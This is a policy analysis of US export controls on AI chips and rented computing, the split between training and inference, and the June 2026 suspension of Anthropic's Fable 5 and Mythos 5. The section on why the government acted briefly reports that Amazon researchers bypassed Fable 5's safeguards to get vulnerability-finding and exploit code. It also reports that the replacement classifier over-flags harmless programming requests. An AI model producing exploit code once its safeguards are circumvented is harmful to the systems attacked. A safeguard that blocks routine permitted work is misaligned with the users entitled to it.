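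Unlike frontier developers, a country that only uses AI does no frontier research, so practically all its computing would go to serving, fine-tuning and other ordinary work. Worldwide, too, most AI computing is outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, while Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million. Google and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI computing, and Epoch AI notes that they split it between frontier AI, cloud customers and other internal uses. Those other uses include choosing which advertisements people see.

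Developers have a theoretical reason to spend heavily on both training and inference. A company can improve its AI's answers with more of either, but each gives diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that a company able to trade one for the other should spend comparable amounts on each. If it spent nearly everything on one, moving some of the computing to the other would give better results for the same money.

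How much computing a training-only control would free for customers also depends on this split. If Anthropic had moved all its computing to paying customers in early 2026, it could have served nearly four times as much demand. A ban on only the largest final runs would directly free far less, since those runs accounted for only about $500 million of OpenAI's $6.8 billion in computing spending in 2024. More would become available if the company also gave up the experiments that prepare for such runs. A capacity cap has the opposite effect, because research and customers must compete for a smaller total.

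### Growing demand and shortages

Demand for tokens has been growing faster than the computing to supply them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, models how many tokens the world's chips could serve. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they estimated that supply was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. Epoch AI describes the analysis as informal and warns that the two figures are hard to compare directly.

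In a later estimate, from November 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic speed had grown 2.6 times. Better memory and links between chips had increased the output from each unit of arithmetic speed. A country whose cap counted only arithmetic speed could therefore get more service by choosing chips with better memory. The 4.6-times growth in capacity was still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

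Several Chinese developers ran short of capacity and passed the shortage on to customers:

- **Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.** From 23 January 2026 it accepted only 20% of its usual daily number of new subscriptions to its coding assistant. Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars* gives the company's explanation, which was that a surge of users after the launch of its GLM-4.7 model had strained its computing resources. In February Zhipu raised prices for new subscribers by at least 30%. It again cited the rapid increase in users, as Li and Cash (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*, reported for Reuters.
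- **Kimi.** This service, run by Moonshot AI, stopped selling its coding plan directly after 20 August 2026. *AI Coding Plan*, a reference page on subscriptions, gives the reason as tight computing resources and says that existing subscribers had priority.
- **DeepSeek.** It limited access to its API in 2025 to manage the load on its servers, according to LongPort.

These companies attributed the restrictions to demand and limited capacity. Export controls may have worsened the shortages by keeping advanced chips scarce in China, but the announcements do not show by how much. Zhipu's own priorities may also have contributed. In the first half of 2025, the company spent twenty times as much on research computing as on serving customers, so it might have been able to move some of that computing to its coding assistant.

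American companies with access to the best chips have had the same problem. Anthropic says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". In the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, customer demand exceeded the company's capacity, and it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. An excluded state would find it harder to do the same, because its suppliers could refuse to sell it extra capacity at any price.

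Demand may not keep growing at this rate. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the spring of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but grew only about 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* suggests that demand for its coding agent and other products could be nearing saturation. The shortage of capacity in the same quarter is another possible explanation, since a company without enough chips cannot produce more tokens to sell.

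### Cheaper tokens and smaller models

The strongest reason to expect ordinary use to need fewer chips is that the cost per token keeps falling. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference fell by 90% in 18 months. If hardware needs fell at the same rate, the 870,000 chips needed for heavy use would drop to 87,000 after 18 months and to 8,700 after three years. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because it is more efficient. But prices can also fall because of smaller profit margins or newer chips, and a newer chip uses up more of a cap measured in computing speed.

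Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that as computing has become cheaper, use has grown so much that total spending on it has kept rising. It calls this a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased total coal consumption. At the growth rates above, demand would rise about thirtyfold in 18 months while the cost of each token fell tenfold, so the country would need about three times as many chips. Under a fixed cap on chips, it could still get about ten times as much work from AI as it does now, rather than thirty. A cap would therefore allow ordinary use to grow, but more slowly than in countries without one.

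Using smaller models can immediately reduce the number of chips needed. If half the tokens in the heavy-use example went to a model with 8 billion parameters, the country would need about 530,000 chips. At 80% it would need 320,000, and at 100% 190,000, still nearly six times as many as the frontier run. A small model may need more attempts to finish a task, which would offset some of the reduction.

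The share of business tasks that a smaller model can do well is uncertain. Many firms want AI to sort messages, extract figures from invoices or translate routine letters. These jobs, like the clinical conversations that McFadyen and colleagues tested, would probably gain little from long reasoning. For longer work, even the best models may be too weak. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test on real tasks from its staff in which none of six models, including the two highest-rated at the time, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Zhipu's surge of subscribers after a model launch suggests that people who use coding agents care about getting a better model.

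The health ministry's chatbot is at the low end of this range. If ten million people each asked one question a day, and each exchange took 5,000 tokens including the relevant guidelines, the service would need about 430 H100s with the original model and about 90 with the smaller one. Almost any cap aimed at frontier training would leave enough chips for that. Any shortage would affect firms that want agents to write software, analyse data or do research all day, and a government with a fixed number of chips would have to decide which of these firms got them.

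## US limits on computing capacity and their exemptions for ordinary use

Lawmakers can shield ordinary users from a limit on chips by exempting small quantities or particular uses, and the United States has tried both. In January 2025 it created an exception for small purchases of chips. Since November 2026 it has restricted rented computing above a certain quantity, but exempted systems that recommend products or posts. Both the exception and the limit apply whether the chips train models or run them.

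### The low-volume exception of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries could still receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million per calendar year without a licence. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the White House described this as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs". According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the exception existed because such low amounts of computing do not present significant risks to national security.

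The allowance was generous to ordinary users. Under the earlier serving assumptions for a country of 20 million workers, 1,700 H100s could supply light use to about 2 million people. Each buyer had its own allowance, so ten companies in one country could together have imported 17,000 chips in a year, enough for light use by all 20 million workers. But 1,700 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, as many as Belfield estimates were used to train GPT-4. A developer could also have pooled the allowances of several front companies, a problem that Heim and Egan had seen in small sales of chips.

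The same rule also included a control based on training compute. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a new licence requirement for sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. This came closer to singling out frontier AI than any limit on chips, because it depended on the amount of computation used to train a model. However, it restricted only the transfer of finished models and did not limit training.

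The exception was never tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS also published a warning that did distinguish training from use. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, suppliers were to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company would use their chips to train models for companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS said such models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The red flag did not cover running a finished model for a Chinese retailer.

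### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but many rented them in neighbouring countries. To restrict this, BIS issued the interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in force since 19 November 2026. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries. They include China, Russia and Iran, but also Cambodia, Haiti and Zimbabwe, which have no frontier AI developers.

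A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or will do so. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to exceed the limit:

| Hardware | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
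| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit counts arithmetic speed but not memory, so a customer can rent as many H200s as H100s and get 43% more memory bandwidth for generating answers. The H20 appears not to count towards the limit at all, because the new rule leaves the thresholds for controlled chips unchanged (Greenberg Traurig, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). However, BIS can extend the licence requirement to other items by notifying companies.

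Operators cannot stay under the limit by dividing the chips among several linked sites. Data centres count as linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. In principle this favours inference over pre-training. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected suppliers and run separate copies of a model, but a pre-training run would need fast links between the sites. But large online services also balance their workloads across sites, so their sites may count as linked. It is unclear whether a customer links unrelated suppliers by spreading requests across them.

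A supplier counts as knowing about a prohibited use if it is aware that one is highly probable, so it cannot avoid responsibility by not asking. It must obtain evidence that the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

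The duty continues after delivery. A data centre in the Netherlands might lawfully buy chips for European customers and later offer 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. BIS would treat this change of use as a new transfer, and the operator would need a licence even if the chips stayed in place.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Katten describes for most direct sales to covered companies. Officials could approve a large translation service and refuse a training run of the same size, a distinction the limit itself does not make. However, a business that depends on the computing cannot count on approval, and no licence exceptions are available.

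Operators of existing services have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that applying by then is not enough. The requirement covers data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to covered companies, but the rule does not define the phrase. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS probably means anything above the 12 million limit.

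The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, according to The National Law Review, because chips installed there have not left the country. The rule would thus let a Chinese company rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia while requiring a licence for 758 in Malaysia. That makes sense if the aim is to keep such customers where American authorities can watch them. Access to American data centres does not help a customer who wants computing under its own government's laws or in a third country.

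Two other provisions restrict smaller amounts of computing. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. BIS considers these countries likely places for chips to be diverted to prohibited users. The rule also abolishes the low-volume exception, so a Brazilian hospital that wants eight H100s of its own will usually need a licence, even though Brazil is not embargoed and the hospital is not training anything near the frontier.

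The other provision dates from 2023, when BIS began to require licences for chips exported "for an entity" from an embargoed country. BIS now maintains that this has always included chips in a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing. As BIS describes it, the test has no minimum size, so a foreign data centre with 100 H100s could need a licence if one Chinese insurer used 51 of them, although that is far below the limit of 758. Even before the new rule, Nvidia had reportedly told data-centre clients to keep Chinese customers below 49% of capacity (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

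### Whether customers are counted together

Suppose a data centre in Japan has three customers from embargoed countries. A contractor uses 430 H100s to run the health ministry's chatbot, a bank uses 200 to detect fraud, and an insurer uses 200 to process claims. Each is well below the limit, but together they use 830 chips. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them combined.

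Lawyers disagree about whether the limit applies to each company separately or to companies' combined access. The rule uses the plural "companies", which suggests a combined total. WilmerHale likewise writes that BIS counts the access that companies covered by the rule receive. Katten describes a limit on computing for "a" company from a restricted country and advises operators to track the total for each customer group. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) also paraphrases the limit as applying to "an entity". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule does not clearly resolve the question.

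The plural wording makes a combined total somewhat more likely, but it is weak evidence because laws often use the plural for a single case. The definition of aggregate TPP explains how to add up chips but not which customers' chips to count together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

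If the limit applies to each customer separately, almost any small or medium-sized firm can rent the computing capacity it needs. If it applies to all covered customers together, a cloud company with linked sites can reach it through hundreds of small accounts, none of them used for training. Counting customers separately need not make the rule easy to evade, because Katten's method would still treat the subsidiaries of one parent as a single customer. Until BIS decides how to count customers, a cautious operator will count them all together and may turn small ones away to avoid applying for a licence.

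The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves covered companies from the rest. Katten, another law firm, recommends contracts that prohibit use and resale by companies from restricted countries. Such a clause would exclude a Cambodian firm that wanted to rent ten chips, even though the law permits it to do so.

### What fits under the limit

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year. Under the earlier serving assumptions, they could instead serve 875,000 light users or 17,500 heavy users. The table shows what one customer could do at the limit, including training times for the three hypothetical models used to illustrate the treaty proposals.

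| Work | Computing needed | Possible with 758 H100s? |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry's chatbot, 10 million questions a day | 430 H100s | Yes |
| Light use by 20 million workers | 17,000 H100s | No, about 22 times too much |
| Heavy use by 20 million workers | 870,000 H100s | No, more than 1,100 times too much |
| Training the 8-billion-parameter model | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes, in four weeks |
| Training the 70-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, in eight months |
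| Training the model with 100 billion active parameters | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Only in about two years |
| Frontier training run | 10²⁶ FLOP | No, more than ten years |

The limit blocks a frontier run at any one data centre. It allows a fair amount of mid-scale training, including runs that MIRI's draft agreement would ban, since a developer could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks. But a company whose chatbot attracts a million users will need more than 758 chips, even if it has never trained a model. The rule thus restricts large users of computing, which include successful ordinary services as well as frontier developers.

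A limit of 8,000 H100s, about ten times as high, would still stretch a frontier training run to a year. A supplier has reason to set the limit lower, because a customer can rent from several data centres at once and reinforcement learning can use scattered groups of chips. But each reduction in the limit also reduces the computing available to large services.

Chinese developers' plans before the rule suggest that it would affect inference in practice. Tom's Hardware, citing CNBC, reported that Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, was negotiating with at least one European data centre for 8,000 or more GPUs, mainly for inference but also potentially for training. If these were B200s, from the Nvidia generation after the H100, 8,000 of them would be 24 times the limit. The rule would require a licence for such a cluster even if Moonshot never trained on it. But a supplier could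 not assume that a frontier developer would use its inference chips only for inference.

### Recommender systems and resold models

The rule exempts only one use by name, the commercial recommender system. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for sorting, screening or recommending the goods, services or posts that a business offers its customers. The system must base its choices on users' behaviour, past transactions or the attributes of the items. Because such systems serve so many people, the exemption can spare very large amounts of computing.

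Greenberg Traurig adds that a system does not qualify for the exemption if it generates new text, images, audio, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. A shop could use thousands of chips to choose which shoes each customer sees, but the system would lose the exemption if it also wrote a sentence explaining the choice. A translation service and the ministry's chatbot would not qualify either, because both generate text. A bank's fraud detector generates nothing new, but it also seems not to qualify because it does not suggest commercial products or content.

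The exemption shows that BIS is willing to sort computing by purpose when it can describe the purpose narrowly. Recommender systems are an easy case because they were a large business before chatbots existed and are of little use for designing a weapon. The exemption in effect treats roughly the commercial AI of ten years ago as "ordinary". It appears to allow a retailer to train a recommender as well as run it, but it does not cover generative models even when they only answer routine questions, so it does not separate training from inference.

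Even this exemption applies only if the supplier reports the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it has performed. The use must also be exclusive, which it no longer is if the customer runs other work on the same chips overnight. Katten also found an apparent contradiction in the rule. Its text excludes recommender systems from the licence requirement, but under its preamble, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

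The preamble also affects generative services. It extends the restriction to data centres whose direct customer is not from an embargoed country but trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the rule's term for what most people call AI, and D:5 is the list of arms-embargoed countries. Suppose a French start-up rents 2,000 H100s in Norway and sells a legal-research assistant to law firms in Paris and Shenzhen. The Norwegian operator may have to find out what the start-up sells and to whom, even though no one in Shenzhen rents a chip and no one trains a model.

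It is hard to tell how much computing the operator should then count, because the law firms in Shenzhen buy answers, and the same chip may produce an answer for a customer in Paris a moment later. If BIS counts only the share of computing that serves covered companies, the start-up could have many Chinese customers before reaching the limit. If it counts all 2,000 chips because covered companies can reach the model that runs on them, one Chinese customer would be enough to reach the limit. The first method would be much narrower, but an operator could use it only if its customers disclosed where their own customers come from.

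### The security case and the legal doubt

BIS's case for the rule is mostly about training. According to Greenberg Traurig, the aim is to keep covered companies from remotely using large volumes of advanced chips to train advanced models. The dangers BIS names are the development of weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance. BIS also argues for consistency, since a company barred from buying a chip because of what it could do with it creates much the same risk by renting that chip in another country.

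The most prominent example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that appeared in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a news report on the allegation. Nvidia's chief disagrees with the White House, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026).

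According to other reports, at least some of the computing came from Chinese suppliers. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarises an account by The Information, whose sources said Moonshot had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single provider had enough Blackwell chips. Engineers improved the network between the data centres so that the chips could be used together for training. This is compatible with Kratsios's claim if one of the providers kept its servers in Thailand, but neither account establishes that.

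In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips per server, the deal would total about 13.8 million TPP, just above the new limit. But the limit applies to lawful sales to foreign data centres. Chips already inside China are a problem of smuggling and enforcement, which stricter rules for data centres in Norway or Japan would do little to solve.

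Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Hindustan Times that the rule was long overdue and opens a key supply route to scrutiny. He cited research by a former OpenAI researcher who found that nearly every leading Chinese model had been trained on frontier hardware. He expects the cost to operators to be small, since they should already know whom they serve. That may be true of an operator with twenty large customers, but it is less plausible for one that must also trace its customers' customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some companies will have to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

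Fedasiuk and several law firms also say the government has changed its view of its own powers. In 2009 BIS advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill, which BIS had supported, would give the agency explicit authority over remote access, but it has not become law.

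BIS's reply is that the new limit formally applies to exports and transfers of chips, which it can regulate, and that renting out computing is only the use that triggers the limit. This argument works fairly well for new shipments but is harder to defend for chips that a foreign company already owns, when the only change is whose work they run. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals "contestable". If a court rejected those claims, BIS would keep its control over new chips but might lose much of its control over those already abroad.

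### Early effects in China

There are few early accounts from Chinese businesses. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Korea Times, draws on interviews with three people about a week after the rule appeared. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described a short-term "total lockdown" consisting of the chip restrictions and American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs. Zhang Yi, the founder of the research firm iiMedia, expected acute short-term pressure on large language model training and data centre construction.

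Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, said the effect on firms building AI into their products had been minimal. He said very few of these firms train their own models, and those that do "don't need very high-end computing power". His account is consistent with the calculations above, since most of these firms would stay far below 758 H100s.

None of the three interviewees works for a company that develops frontier models, and Jia speaks for only one kind of application. The interviews also took place long before the February deadline, while existing rental services could still continue. Firms like Jia's mostly depend on models that larger companies run, so a shortage would reach them later, as higher prices or limits on use. The Information reported that Moonshot had already stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of K3's launch because it lacked GPUs.

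Chinese chips may replace some of the lost computing. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect developers to rely more on domestic chips, and Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design. But The Information reported waits of up to six months for the large Chinese servers that frontier models need. Beijing has added to the scarcity by discouraging the use of H20s and blocking imports of H200s, which the United States has been willing to license since January 2026. If a Chinese firm runs short of computing in 2027, its own government may therefore be partly responsible.

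## Using hosted models and rented computing from abroad

A country that is short of chips can still use AI that runs elsewhere. The fourth premise relies on this: if foreign providers sell excluded states good access to finished models, those states lose little by lacking the hardware. For most routine work, a hosted model is technically a good substitute for owning chips, but access depends on the permission of providers and their governments. In June 2026 the US government withdrew two leading models from every foreign customer in a single evening, and American AI companies already refuse to serve firms from several of the states most likely to be denied chips.

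### Three services

Foreign providers sell access to hosted models and rent out chips, and some also sell fine-tuning through an interface. For fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, the provider adjusts a copy of its model, and the customer sends prompts to that copy. The adjusted weights usually stay with the provider.

| Service | What the customer can do | What the provider sees | What the provider can stop | What data leaves the country |
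|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Use the provider's models as they are | Prompts, answers, volume and account details | One answer, one user or a whole country | Every prompt and attached document |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Adapt a provider's model to a task | The same, plus the training examples | A training job or the adapted model | Prompts and all the examples |
| Rented chips | Run or train any model that fits | Identity, amount of computing, network traffic | The whole rental, but rarely one use of it | Everything the customer puts on the machines |

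The services also differ in what the customer keeps if the provider leaves. A health ministry that rents chips for its chatbot can copy its model to another company's machines. If it fine-tuned a provider's closed model, it keeps only its training examples and must fine-tune a different model. A ministry that uses a hosted model without fine-tuning it has less to rebuild, but it should still check a new model's medical answers before patients use it.

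### The case for buying from abroad

A hosted model requires no capital or specialist staff, and the customer pays only for what it uses. Suppose a hospital's staff ask 10,000 questions a day, and for each one the model reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,000. In late 2025 Anthropic's mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so the hospital would pay about $99,000 a year. Renting the nine H100s needed to hold DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $158,000 a year at $2 an hour each, and they would be idle most of the time.

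At national scale the comparison reverses. At the same list price, the ministry's 10 million questions a day would cost $99 million a year, while 430 H100s would cost about $7.5 million. The two models are not equally good, a large customer could negotiate a discount, and the ministry would have to pay engineers to run its own service. Even so, a country that moved all its AI use abroad could pay much more than the chips would have cost.

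Hosted access is also the only way to use the best closed models, because their developers do not release the weights. A supplier that withholds chips but sells access might therefore give its customers better AI than they could have run themselves.

The supplier gains finer control because it can see how much a customer uses and change the terms at any time. An exporter cannot do this after a sale, as Heim and Egan argued about rented chips. They proposed that cloud companies report every six months how much computing each region was buying. They also suggested a cryptographic method that would let rival companies find out whether they were serving the same near-threshold customer without sharing their customer lists.

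They would have denied large-scale computing to firms on the US list of restricted entities but not, at that stage, to whole countries. They thought a blanket ban would take business from American cloud companies, send Chinese customers to less regulated countries and give China another reason to build its own chips. Their argument is stronger for hosted models, because a customer who only sends prompts cannot start a pre-training run. A supplier concerned only with frontier training could let such customers buy as many answers as they liked.

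A supplier can shut off a customer's access at any moment, and for a long time most customers treated this risk as remote.

### The 2026 licence requirement on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

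At 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg.

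Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The order therefore explains Fable 5's suspension of about 18 days, though only indirectly for American customers. The government had barred foreign persons, and Americans lost the model because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A provider that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, but its foreign customers would still have lost access.

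#### Why the government acted

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems.

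Other accounts suggest different motives for the order. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than with foreign users. The motive matters to anyone planning to depend on a hosted model, because a provider can fix a safeguard but may not be able to settle a political dispute.

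In this case, a technical remedy was available. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Customers got the product back in a slightly more restrictive form, because the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to its older model Opus 4.8.

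#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

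It is also unclear whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" it. A Fable user receives text, not the model's weights or source code. The same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer its source code.

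Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build something on the export list. According to the Harvard essay, Lutnick's letter targeted the models and did not mention particular answers.

No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order, but the case ended after access returned, according to a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Jeffrey Kessler, the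 head of the export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global reports. The government could therefore try the same approach again.

#### What customers lost

Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, and Birchall reports that its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. All of these customers lost Fable 5, which they had had for only three days, but they kept every other Claude model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper that has not been peer reviewed, cites an account of businesses whose work stopped mid-task. Such cases probably did limited economic damage, because few firms can rebuild their operations around a new model in three days.

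Governments that wanted the models for cyber defence had more to lose. American officials told Britain there was "zero chance" of an exemption when it asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU negotiated with the White House over a commercial product because Anthropic had no power to restore access.

The harm was small mainly because of timing. The legal theory behind the order would apply equally to a model that customers had relied on for two years, or to all of a company's models at once. Cloud contracts commonly promise 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of interruption a year. Fable 5 was unavailable for about fifty times as long. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually have no contractual remedy when the law forces a provider to withdraw a service.

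### Customers whom providers refuse

The June order was temporary and covered both allies and rivals, but some countries are normally excluded. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of places where they offer their services, and as of 2025 neither list included mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported places more strictly in July 2024.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restriction to cover any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters in an unsupported place such as China, wherever the company itself operates. A Chinese retailer's subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot use Claude to answer customers' emails. The US limit on rented capacity also depends on the parent company, but it starts at 758 H100s in one data centre, so the same subsidiary could lawfully rent hundreds of H100s.

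This is a serious problem for the fourth premise. Many of the firms concerned cannot use the best American models, partly because the developers choose not to serve them, so a government that promised to restrict only training could not guarantee access to those models. Firms inside and outside China can use Chinese providers instead, but Zhipu and Moonshot both ran short of capacity in 2026 and limited new subscriptions.

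#### Distillation

One reason providers give for refusing customers is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, copied abilities from Claude this way. Distillation does not require the original model's weights, and it can take far less computing than developing the original did.

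Selling a model's answers can also help the buyer train other models, which makes it harder for a supplier to separate the two. The training data can be small. DeepSeek made small reasoning models by fine-tuning other open models on only about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the set would total 4 billion tokens. A company with 2,000 employees would use that many in 20 days at the light-use rate of 100,000 tokens per worker a day.

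A provider therefore cannot tell from volume alone whether a customer is distilling its model. It can look for odd patterns, such as thousands of accounts asking systematically varied questions, but this requires reading customers' prompts. Refusing everyone from a distrusted country is cheaper and more certain, but it also shuts out the retailer using the model for emails. Preventing distillation is a training-related reason to limit hosted access, but the limit mostly affects people who are not training anything.

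#### A sanctions cut-off

Sanctions can also cut companies off from ordinary software. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Nayara runs a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity and sells fuel at thousands of filling stations. Within days of the sanctions, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and access to its own data. Nayara objected that it had paid for the services and that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to cut them off. Microsoft restored the service after Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court.

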